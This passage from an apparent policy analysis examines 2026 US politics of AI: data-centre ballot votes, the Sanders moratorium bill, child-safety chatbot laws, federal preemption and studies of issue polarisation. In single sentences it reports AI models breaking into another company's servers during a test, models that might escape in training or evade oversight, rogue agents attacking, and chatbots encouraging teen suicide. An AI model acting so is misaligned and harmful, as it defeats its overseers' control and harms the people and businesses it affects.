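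Sanders, unlike Hawley, put jobs and the danger to humanity into a single bill, and he attached both to data centres.

### What the towns voted on

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, spread across 18 municipalities. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*, lists them place by place:

| Measures | Where | What voters decided |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Thirteen municipalities, including Sunbury, Trenton and Piqua | Whether to ban or heavily restrict data centres, often those above 25 megawatts |
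| 4 | Wilmington | Whether to rezone four rural sites for a data centre project |
| 2 | Monroe and Sprigg townships | Whether to restrict large data centres to preserve farmland |
| 1 | Ashville | Whether to block a campus already under construction |
| 1 | Perry | Whether developers must limit noise and offer financial guarantees before getting tax breaks |

The data centre industry lost all 21 ballot initiatives in Ohio (*Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*, The Highland County Press). Few of the votes were close. Trenton passed its ban by 80% to 20%, about 80% of Wilmington's voters rejected all four rezonings, and more than 87% of Perry's voters approved the conditions on tax breaks.

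The other measures were in California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. The industry's one win came in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review of industrial projects (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). Mahoney describes the other 40 results as bans or halts to planned facilities, which overstates a few of them, such as the measure in Perry that only set terms.

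Cities had begun holding such votes earlier in the year. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted about two to one to restrict future data centres, although President Trump backed the project there (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). Monterey Park, California, then banned them outright by 10,321 votes to 1,362 (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*).

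The measures covered power use, land, noise and taxes, and none of Ohio's set any rule for what an AI model may do. A 25-megawatt limit would stop a data centre that streams films as well as one that trains the world's most dangerous model. Voters' reasons were mostly local too. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions energy bills, land use, local control and the economic impact of AI. Jamil Davis, who organises Black voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door.

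Still, a town can refuse a building permit but can't license an AI model or order a company to test one. Some people who fear AI itself may have voted against a data centre because it was the only vote on AI they were offered. Pollsters could test this by asking half of a sample about a data centre and the other half about a factory that uses as much water and power. If people objected much more to the data centre, dislike of AI would probably explain part of the difference.

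The 40 results also exaggerate how uniform opinion is across the country, because citizens' petitions put more than half of the measures on the ballot, and people seldom gather signatures in places that welcome a project. National polls are a better guide, and they also show opposition. Gallup found in May that about 70% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, and in the NBC exit poll in November 76% of voters said they would oppose one in their community. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) had cited a September poll in which 44% would welcome one nearby. Differences in wording may explain some of the change, but probably not all of it.

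### A local fight with a party advantage

The division is more local than regional, because people object to the particular data centre that a company wants to build near them. The ten states include Maine, Florida, Kansas and California, which are in different parts of the country. Ohio is prominent partly because it has more than 200 working data centres and had over 125 local moratoriums by September.

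Party matters less in views on data centres among local residents than among politicians. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans in its exit polls opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans. Saunders noted months before the election that the backlash had been stronger in rural and Republican places than in Democratic cities. Voters in Festus, Missouri, had voted out half of their city council over a data centre.

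Democrats and Republicans do differ about the costs. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), a survey conducted in February and March, 45% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on household utility costs over the next decade. The 16-point gap is well outside the margin of error of about six points. But a quarter of all respondents weren't sure, and more Republicans expected a negative effect than a positive one (29% to 17%).

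Democratic candidates gained from the issue, or at least were not hurt by it. Democrats whose platforms took a hard line on data centres ended long Republican control of the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reports that a Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas. The climate advocacy group Climate Power released the poll and had reason to publicise that result, and Democrats were ahead on nearly everything that autumn.

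Texas shows how few politicians were willing to defend the build-out by the end. Gina Hinojosa, the Democratic challenger, promised a moratorium and blamed Governor Greg Abbott for the speed of construction. Abbott, a Republican, had already told the state's environmental regulator on 21 September to stop issuing data centre permits, but he still lost. Neither candidate proposed to keep building at the old pace, so voters were mostly deciding whom they trusted to slow construction.

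If Republican leaders keep retreating, the dispute may never become a lasting party division, because neither party will be defending construction. Or Trump may continue to support construction, and Republican voters may gradually come round to his view. The exit polls don't show which is more likely, but a higher power bill gives a family a reason to resist their party's position, and people have no such reason on most technology questions.

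### What the exit polls measured

In an NBC poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but the question combines two subjects. Someone angry about a substation, someone worried about losing work to a chatbot, and someone who expects AI to cause human extinction could all give the same answer.

Voters who call data centres an important factor may support or oppose them. On the NBC questions, 76% of voters opposed a local data centre and 56% called the subject a crucial or major factor. If the same voters answered both questions, at least 32% must have done both (76 + 56 − 100). The rest of the 56%, or 24% of voters, could in theory have supported data centres, though most of them surely did not.

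Voters also had bigger concerns than data centres. *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that the economy was the top concern of voters NBC polled. CBS News found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important issue. The two networks have pooled their exit-poll interviews in past elections, so these findings may come from the same people and not be independent.

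The 56% is still remarkably high for a subject that hardly registered in earlier elections, and it shows that AI in some form has reached a mass audience. It isn't evidence that voters had stopped caring about catastrophe, because no question separated that fear from the others. Stanciuc mentions earlier polls in Iowa and Ohio in which voters put AI safety ahead of winning the AI race, so the two concerns seem to have coexisted in the state with the most ballot measures.

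### Sanders's moratorium

The moratorium Sanders proposed in March 2026 is the clearest attempt to combine these concerns. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it with him and introduced a House version in June. The bill would ban building or upgrading AI data centres nationwide until Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described the bill as an attempt to link data centres, the most visible form of AI in many communities, with the technology itself.

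The bill's text, published by Sen. Bernie Sanders's office as the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), requires three kinds of law before building could resume:

| Subject | Conditions for ending the moratorium |
|---|---|
| Safety | The federal government approves AI products before release, to ensure among other things that they don't threaten "the future of humanity" |
| Work and wealth | Policies prevent job displacement, and the public shares the wealth that AI companies generate |
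| New data centres | No rise in electricity bills, no environmental harm, no subsidies, union jobs, and a local right to refuse |

The bill therefore contains the specialists' demand in a strong form. It also quotes the 2023 open letter at length, including its call for governments to impose a moratorium if laboratories would not pause. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, describes the aim in its first sentence as a "reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". Sanders told reporters that AI was "literally an existential threat to the existence of the human race", according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*.

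However, jobs take up more of the argument. The bill's findings begin with a statement that experts and industry leaders have warned of "catastrophic consequences", followed by a list of ten people. Six of the ten entries concern machines replacing workers. In another, Geoffrey Hinton estimates the chance of human extinction. The other three cover surveillance, the scale of the coming change, and a data centre in Louisiana that will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans.

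The word "catastrophic" has changed meaning in this debate. In a February statement, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office said AI would probably have a catastrophic impact on working-class Americans, and gave the loss of tens of millions of jobs as its example. Someone could agree with everything the statement says about catastrophe without ever thinking about mass death or a loss of human control.

Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez made a still broader argument, mentioning surveillance by immigration officers, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills before the "existential harm" of AI to society. Her office's June announcement, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), puts the economic and environmental impacts ahead of safety.

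The package loses some potential supporters as well as gaining others. To back the bill, a Republican who wants federal testing of dangerous models would also have to accept union labour agreements and the sharing of AI companies' wealth. Since the ban would continue until every condition was met, Congress couldn't lift it with a safety law alone. When the sponsors announced the bill, the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber, in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. Sanders complained that his allies in the Democratic leadership weren't taking the issue seriously enough.

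### Would fewer data centres make AI safer?

The safety argument for limiting data centre construction is that companies usually need more computing power to train a more capable model and to run the experiments that come before it. Stopping new data centres would leave companies with the machines they already have. A building that uses as much power as a city is also hard to hide, so inspectors could enforce a construction limit more easily than a rule about computer code.

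Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a company's hardware doubles each year and better methods triple what the same hardware can do. Its effective computing power then grows sixfold a year, or 36-fold in two years. If the hardware is frozen, only the threefold improvement from methods remains, and 36-fold growth takes about three and a quarter years. In this example, a total freeze would delay the company by about 15 months. The delay would be longer if researchers need new machines to find better methods, which they probably do to some extent.

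Companies could also work around a freeze. One that uses a quarter of its chips for training could double that share by cutting the computing power it gives customers by a third. It might also build data centres abroad, although the bill is meant to prevent this by banning exports of AI hardware to any country without comparable laws. Few if any countries would qualify at first, so the ban would apply to allies as well as China. The ban partly answers the objection that a pause at home helps rivals, but China would still have the chips it makes itself, and the ban would cause a much larger dispute over trade.

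Requiring approval before release would also miss some of the danger. OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers during a test, before any customer had used them. A law about finished products would not necessarily cover a model that escapes during training, or one that a company keeps for its own research. The moratorium might delay such a model, but the safety law that ended the moratorium might not cover it.

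Local bans do less than a national one because a developer can move to the next county, but they could still cause delays if enough places adopt them. Stanciuc reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the states likely to restrict data centres account for about 45% of planned American capacity. The Texas projects under construction include a 6,400-megawatt site intended mostly for Anthropic. Someone who wants AI to slow down could reasonably welcome such delays, even if the people causing them care only about their water supply.

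This alliance is vulnerable because developers can satisfy the neighbours without making the models any safer. They can pay for their own power stations, use less water, choose emptier land and offer the town more money. The campaign against nuclear testing lost its mass support in a similar way after the explosions moved underground. Hinojosa's moratorium in Texas would last only until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Construction could then resume with no new rule on what companies may train in the data centres.

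## Do child-safety laws replace rules on catastrophic risk or carry them along?

Child-safety laws have done some of both. When federal politicians tried to override state AI laws in 2025 and 2026, they repeatedly offered to spare child-safety laws but not laws on catastrophic risk. Yet concern for children also helped defeat the first attempt, which left states free to pass catastrophic-risk laws later in 2025.

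### Why almost nobody opposes protecting children

The public can name victims of harm from chatbots. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that Juliana, the daughter of Cynthia Montoya of Thornton, Colorado, began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI. *AI Is Shaping Up to Be America’s Next Political Fault Line* (Urwin, 2026) mentions several wrongful-death suits that accuse ChatGPT of acting as a "suicide coach" to teenagers.

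A child-safety lawsuit gives reporters dates, documents and chat transcripts, and a parent can describe the loss to a committee, but nobody can testify about an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened. Schattschneider's idea of visibility fits this difference well, since in child-safety cases people can see both the harm and the company they want the government to restrain.

The remedies are also fairly cheap. Reminding users every three hours that they are talking to a machine costs a company very little, so there is less reason for solution aversion than with a pause in AI development. Companies have more to lose from strict rules on their main products. McQue reports that they have tried to write chatbot laws in ways that exempt some of those products, rather than fight the laws outright.

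Neither party wants to oppose child-safety laws. The GUARD Act, a Senate bill on children and chatbots, had 11 cosponsors by December 2025, seven Democrats and four Republicans, according to *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office. Republicans also had a reputation to defend. In *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats*, published in a conservative outlet, Mitchell (2026) wrote that the party's claim to be pro-family was at stake.

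Most objections come from outside the political parties. Civil liberties and privacy groups call the GUARD Act's language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The technology think tank ITIF argues in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that some companions help minors as tutors or coaches, and that the bill would cut parents out of the decision. These critics accept the bill's aim but dispute its method, so the public hears almost no one argue that the problem isn't worth solving.

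### What the new laws require

Most of the state laws cover companion chatbots, which imitate a continuing relationship with the user. California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), it requires operators to disclose that the chatbot isn't human, have a procedure for mental health crises, block sexual content for minors and make them take breaks.

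Other states have passed similar rules. According to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), all the laws require operators to refer users who mention suicide to crisis services. Connecticut and Rhode Island extend this to users who talk about harming others. The laws differ on whether companies must check users' ages, and most exempt customer service tools, virtual assistants and video game characters. Support is not quite universal, since Arizona's Democratic governor, Katie Hobbs, vetoed her state's bill.

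The duties fall on whoever offers the chatbot to the public, as Eichen explains in *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you*. The developer of the underlying model has these duties only if it also offers the chatbot, and the duties don't grow as its models become more dangerous.

The GUARD Act is stricter than most state laws. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in October 2025, with parents of dead and injured children present. It would ban AI companions for minors and create criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with minors or encourage them to harm themselves. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, but the full Senate had not voted on it by the end of June and does not appear to have done so since.

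The House also passed a package of online safety bills by a wide margin on 29 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). A Senate committee then advanced four bills of its own, including rules on chatbots, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Wide support for protecting children online has therefore not been enough to pass a federal chatbot law, so the failure of federal bills on catastrophic risk needs no special explanation.

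### Which state laws would survive preemption

Preemption proposals are a better test than a list of laws, because their drafters had to decide which state laws were worth sparing. In the table, "blocked" includes laws that a state could enforce only by giving up federal money.

| Proposal | State child-safety laws | State laws on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Senate moratorium, June 2025 | Blocked unless they applied generally | Blocked |
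| Blackburn–Cruz compromise, 29 June 2025 | Exempt unless they burdened AI too much | Blocked |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Exempt from the bill the White House was to draft | No exemption |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Exempt if they apply generally, otherwise unclear | Blocked where they regulate development |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Untouched if they cover use or deployment | Replaced by federal rules |

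The moratorium was part of a large budget bill and would have lasted ten years. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican behind the Senate version, first wanted to bar states that regulated AI from a $42 billion broadband fund, but later limited the penalty to a new $500 million fund, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected on behalf of children and of musicians whose voices AI can copy. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed to cut the moratorium to five years and exempt laws protecting either group.

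The exemption was seriously flawed because it covered only laws that didn't place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, pointed out that Tennessee's law against voice cloning applies almost entirely to AI, so its burden is disproportionate by design. The same reasoning would apply to a law on companion chatbots. The exemption was therefore least likely to protect the state laws that addressed dangers from AI most directly.

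Blackburn abandoned the deal within a day. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates opposition to the moratorium, because even Cruz voted for the amendment after his compromise collapsed. Blackburn didn't reject preemption altogether. MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill* quotes her as saying that Congress couldn't block state laws until it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) and a privacy law, but she did not ask for any rule on dangerous models.

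On 11 December, President Trump tried another route with an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and told officials to draft a federal law that would override them. The draft had to exempt state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI. Officials could exempt other subjects, but the order didn't name catastrophic risk.

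It also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal standard for reporting and disclosure that would override conflicting state standards. Reporting and disclosure are the main things California's SB 53 requires of developers on catastrophic risk. Leaving catastrophic-risk laws out of the exemptions meant more in December, when SB 53 was already law, than it would have in June, when there were hardly any such laws to exempt.

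This is direct evidence of displacement by the fourth sign, with two reservations. The order didn't single out laws on catastrophic risk, since state laws on discrimination, privacy and employment got no exemption either. The exemption for child-safety laws also limited only what officials could propose to Congress, and did not stop the task force from challenging such a law in court.

The promise became less certain in March 2026, when the White House published its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its recommendations begin with protecting children, but they ask Congress to exempt from preemption only "generally applicable" child-protection laws, such as bans on child sexual abuse material. Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, notes that this could allow preemption of laws written specifically for chatbots. The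 law firm Steptoe, in *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework*, reads the same document as preserving child-safety laws.

The framework is clearer on catastrophic risk. States "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", and Congress should not create a new body to regulate AI. Kraus expects that the restriction on states would threaten SB 53's requirement that developers publish and follow a safety plan, though perhaps not its requirement to report incidents. National security agencies would have to understand what the most advanced models can do, but the framework contains no limits on those models.

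### The trade of June 2026

In June the White House offered to meet half of Blackburn's condition. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) describes a package that would block state AI regulation for three years. In return, Congress would pass KOSA, age verification rules and the NO FAKES Act, which covers unauthorised digital copies of a person's voice or likeness. Blackburn's office said the package was not "blanket pre-emption of all laws regulating AI or child safety", according to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026).

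Exempting child-safety laws from preemption can break up the coalition that opposes it. Suppose that 70 of 100 senators oppose preemption, 45 of them only because it would void laws that protect children. An exemption that satisfies those 45 leaves 25 opponents. Congress can then override every other state AI law even if no one has argued that those laws are bad. The 1963 test ban similarly removed fallout from the argument about nuclear weapons.

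The talks also pushed aside a bill on catastrophic risk for part of June, when a bargain over children and artists seemed more likely to pass. Axios concluded from the talks that the proposal by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan was unlikely to be the vehicle for AI policy in that Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that their draft, the Great American AI Act, required developers with revenue above $500 million to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk of a model used inside the company evading oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

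But the child-safety groups didn't take the offer. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reports that by 24 June they were uncomfortable with overriding state laws, and White House factions disagreed about how many laws to override. The House and Senate also disagreed about whether KOSA should require platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The groups therefore didn't behave like the invented 45 senators, since an exemption for child safety didn't satisfy all the people who cared most about children.

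In June, the protections proposed in exchange for preempting state AI laws were mainly for children and artists. By September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state laws but also give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. By December, members of Congress had put forward three newer proposals, the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, and Hashim and colleagues report that all three would leave stronger state laws in force. These changes are the opposite of what we would expect if child safety had permanently replaced catastrophic risk in the negotiations.

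### What catastrophic-risk rules gained

The defeat of the 2025 moratorium is the best example of child safety carrying catastrophic-risk law along. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both became law in the following six months. The moratorium might have deterred them, although California could have passed its own rules anyway and given up its share of a $500 million fund.

Few of the people who defeated the moratorium were thinking about catastrophe. Senator Maria Cantwell's side of the commerce committee collected 13 statements against the compromise in *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Five mention children or young people, and others mention dockworkers, robocalls and self-driving cars. None mentions extinction or loss of control. Cantwell's staff chose the extracts, so the selection may instead show which arguments they thought would persuade senators.

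The collection includes Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which works on AI risk. Both opposed the deal and talked about children. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that many laws on AI and children's safety would still fall under the moratorium.

An alliance with child-safety groups can also work against rules on catastrophic risk. When the Great American AI Act appeared, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. He still opposed its preemption clause, partly because states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection, according to Roll Call. The clause wouldn't have preempted state laws on the use or deployment of AI, which probably include most rules on companion chatbots. He may have been right that the draft was too weak, but by his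 reasoning a bill about dangerous models would have to make up for protections on a different subject. An AI-risk group that depends on child-safety allies may struggle to accept a federal law that satisfies only its own demands.

Child safety and catastrophic risk more often share a sponsor than a bill. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sponsor both the GUARD Act and the bill on testing advanced models. Adam Schiff, who sponsors the MONITOR Act, is also the lead cosponsor of a bill on chatbots and children that the Republican John Curtis introduced in June, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). This is evidence that work on child safety doesn't use up a politician's interest in AI, though Congress could still pass only the bills on children.

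Liability is the demand that best fits both causes. Parents who sue a chatbot company want it held responsible for what its product did. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley proposed making companies liable for attacks by their AI agents, as Roll Call reports in *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A 2025 California law already does part of this. Kraus explains that a defendant in a civil case there can't escape blame by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule would help both a grieving family and a business whose servers an escaped agent had damaged.

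A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, but only up to the amount it can pay. If a developer worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, victims could recover at most a tenth of it. Liability therefore gives companies less reason to prevent a catastrophe, relative to the damage, than to prevent harm from a chatbot, and specialists who want testing before release would still need a separate law.

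### Fourteen states against three

Many more states have passed chatbot laws than laws on catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) lists five states that passed chatbot laws in 2025: California, New York, New Hampshire, Utah and Maine. MultiState reports twelve states with companion-chatbot laws in the first half of 2026 but names only eleven. California and New York are on both lists, so together the lists name 14 states. A document from Trahan's office named three states with laws on the most capable models: California, New York and Illinois.

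The comparison is rough because the two chatbot lists use different definitions and some of the laws protect adults as much as children. Legislators were also considering far more chatbot bills. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) reports that nearly 100 had been introduced by August 2026.

One explanation for the gap is displacement by the federal government. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) says that preemption efforts discouraged other state AI rules, while the exemption for child safety "paved the way" for chatbot laws in states run by either party. This is plausible, and MultiState follows state legislation closely, but it gives no count of abandoned bills. The effect was also far from complete. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in the month of Trump's order,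 and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found six months later that states were increasingly regulating AI. Comparing the number of catastrophic-risk bills introduced before and after the order with the number of chatbot bills would show how much the order mattered.

The difficulty of drafting probably explains more. A legislator can copy another state's rule on reminders and crisis referrals, but a rule on catastrophic risk needs a definition of a dangerous model and officials who can judge a developer's safety plan. Idaho would also gain much less from its own version of SB 53 than from a chatbot law, because SB 53 already applies to most of the leading American developers, while a chatbot law protects mainly the children of the state that passes it.

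## Can advocates keep an issue from being absorbed by an older divide?

State legislators have passed AI laws with votes from both parties, so a new issue can stay out of the party divide for a while. In at least one case, however, they did so by removing the most disputed demand. People who worry about AI catastrophe disagree about whether bipartisan support is worth that concession. Some want to keep the subject quiet and nonpartisan. Others would welcome partisan allies, or would join a more popular cause and bargain for their own demand.

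### Five state laws

The closest evidence comes from Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026). They studied state politics between 2019 and 2022, when AI was still new to most legislators and neither party owned the issue. In December 2021 they emailed a survey to 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered. They also examined the hearings, debates and votes behind five laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado, treating the two related Illinois laws as one case study.

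According to Jacobson and colleagues, four things can trigger a split between the parties: how people define the problem, which tool they want the government to use, who speaks for and against it, and which policy area, or "subsystem", it falls under. Insurance, policing and education each have their own lobbyists and long-running arguments, and a new issue placed in one of these areas tends to become part of those arguments. AI could fall under almost any of them. Advocates can therefore practise what Jacobson and colleagues call subsystem shopping, or attaching an issue to the policy area with the friendliest politics.

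The survey found that the parties agreed in general terms about AI. Of all legislators, 65% wanted to start regulating it at once, with no significant difference between the parties, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans regarded its social and ethical risks as a major concern. They disagreed much more about how government should respond. Among Democrats, 67% supported formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, while 53% of Republicans preferred government to monitor AI without formal rules. The parties also split where AI was part of an existing dispute. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. They differed little on self-driving cars, where the figures were 28% and 31%.

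Only 2% of the legislators replied, about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the 29-point gap between the parties on formal regulation has a margin of error of about 17 points. The gap is probably real, but it could be anywhere from about 12 to 46 points. Those who replied may also have been unusually interested in AI, and none were from California or Texas.

The five laws show what the parties did when they had to vote:

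| Law | What it required | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to the workings of algorithms that assess defendants before trial | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019 | Employers must tell applicants, and get their consent, before AI analyses interview videos | Both parties in favour |
| Illinois, 2021 | Employers that let AI alone decide who gets an interview must report applicants' race | Some Republicans against |
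| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers must test their pricing for discrimination and report the results | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022 | Police and schools must pause buying facial recognition | Democrats in favour, Republicans divided |

In Idaho, the first version of the bill also required proof that the algorithms were free from bias. One representative denied that such bias existed. A lawyer for the state's criminal defence association called the bill a "solution in search of a problem", because he thought the real injustice was the bail system that the algorithms might replace. The bill narrowly got out of committee. Its Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, shifted his argument from bias to secrecy, saying that legislators needed at least "to see inside the black box". He then agreed to drop the bias requirement, and the bill passed unanimously.

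So the law passed without a fight because it omitted one of its supporters' original demands. That omission is the fourth sign of displacement, and it appeared without the second, a split along party lines. Advocates who judge success only by whether both parties voted for a bill could easily miss that a demand was dropped.

Idaho is also a weak test of whether a new framing can unite the parties. Republicans dominated the legislature, so the unanimous vote mostly reflected agreement among Republicans. They also had a business reason to agree. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail, had helped draft the bill because algorithms that free defendants without bail threaten its members' income.

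Illinois offers a better comparison, because the same legislature dealt with the same subject twice. The 2019 law required employers only to notify applicants and get their consent, and a Republican called it a good "personal protection bill". Two years later, some Republicans opposed a bill that added a requirement to report race, even though it had no penalties and a Republican, Representative Wheeler, argued for it. But the second bill both required more of employers and reopened the argument about racial discrimination, so it's impossible to tell from the votes which change reduced support.

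Colorado's two laws are the most surprising, because the stricter one won more Republican votes. The insurance bill required testing and reporting without enforcement. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed it or asked for radical changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. Every Republican voted against the bill. The stricter bill, on facial recognition, stopped public bodies from buying a product. Six academics supported it, and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from the facial recognition company Clearview AI.

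Jacobson and colleagues credit the difference partly to the academics and partly to subsystem shopping, because the facial recognition bill combined schools with policing and so avoided the usual argument about crime. Both explanations are reasonable, but two other differences between the laws could also account for the votes. The insurance law restrained private companies, while the facial recognition law restrained the government, which many Republicans distrust. The facial recognition law also faced a young company with little lobbying experience instead of an old, organised industry.

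The term "shopping" may also suggest more planning than there was. Chaney changed his argument after he met resistance, and Colorado's legislators may have put schools and police in one bill simply because both might buy the cameras. The researchers relied on public statements, which seldom reveal intent.

### How far the lesson carries over

None of the five laws dealt with catastrophe, and legislators passed all of them before most people had used a chatbot. The study also covers only bills that became law, so if party divisions killed other AI bills in those years, it would make bipartisanship look easier than it was.

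Still, the four triggers are a useful checklist for concern about AI catastrophe. The issue starts in a good position on the definition of the problem, because losing control of an AI system is a new danger, like Idaho's black box, and neither party has old arguments about it. This is consistent with the small gaps between the parties in polls on the subject.

The choice of policy tool is harder. A requirement to publish a safety plan is about as mild as the first Illinois law, and California's SB 53 requires little more. Requiring government approval before release is formal regulation of private business, which far fewer Republicans than Democrats favoured in the survey. Jacobson and colleagues warn that agreement on mild tools can be a pseudo-consensus. Republicans may accept a notice requirement to head off stronger rules, while Democrats accept it as a first step towards them, so the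 agreement ends when someone proposes those rules.

Academics still have influence with both parties, whose legislators ranked them second among seven groups worth listening to on the ethical and social effects of AI. But AI developers are now better organised than Clearview was in 2022, and their super PACs spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections. An established industry with something to lose could counter them, as the bail insurers did in Idaho. Banks that fear attacks by AI agents might do so, though they also want to use the technology.

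No policy area is obviously favorable for catastrophe rules. Treating them as a national security issue appeals to Republicans but also raises the issue of competition with China. Democrats are familiar with consumer protection, but Colorado's vote in that area split along party lines. Rules on how the government itself uses AI might pass more easily, as they did in Idaho and Colorado, but they would not restrict the companies that build dangerous models.

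### Keeping it quiet and nonpartisan

One group of advocates thinks their issue should stay out of public view, at least where the details matter. In 2021 Simon Bazelon and Matthew Yglesias argued in the newsletter Slow Boring that Congress often passes bipartisan laws because the public isn't paying attention. They called this the Secret Congress. Their examples include a rewrite of federal school policy under Obama and a crackdown on anonymous shell companies under Trump. At the end of 2020, Congress also funded clean energy research and cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons, in a bill that nobody promoted as climate policy.

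Passing a famous bill counts as a win for the president, so the other party's members have a reason to stop it, whatever they think of its contents. They don't have that reason to stop an obscure bill, because passing it wouldn't count as a win. Frances Lee, a political scientist cited in Slow Boring, found that the parties in Congress move further apart on an issue when the president champions it.

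But some of these laws may have been obscure because they were uncontroversial, since reporters ignore bills that nobody is fighting over. Publicity doesn't always prevent a deal, either. Nineteen Republican senators voted for the 2021 infrastructure bill after months of front-page coverage. A fair test would compare bills that began with similar support and differed only in how much publicity they received, which the newsletter's examples don't do.

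Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that once some part of AI policy becomes a major public issue, its fate depends on the general political mood. He expects that if unemployment rises for any reason, people will blame AI, and politicians will connect AI to whatever they were already saying about corporations or culture. In his view, Sanders came to advocate a pause because it suited his older fight against corporate power, so the success of the data-centre moratorium will depend mostly on what voters think of democratic socialism.

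Leicht wants to keep only some issues out of public view. He accepts that large-scale help for displaced workers will never pass without public pressure. He also thinks publicity is good at stopping bills, because people can oppose a bill together without agreeing on what should replace it. The defeat of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws fits this view well. But he puts safety rules for the most advanced models among the policies that need precision. He believes a clumsy rule could do more harm than none, for example by keeping powerful models inside the companies, where the public has less influence over them.

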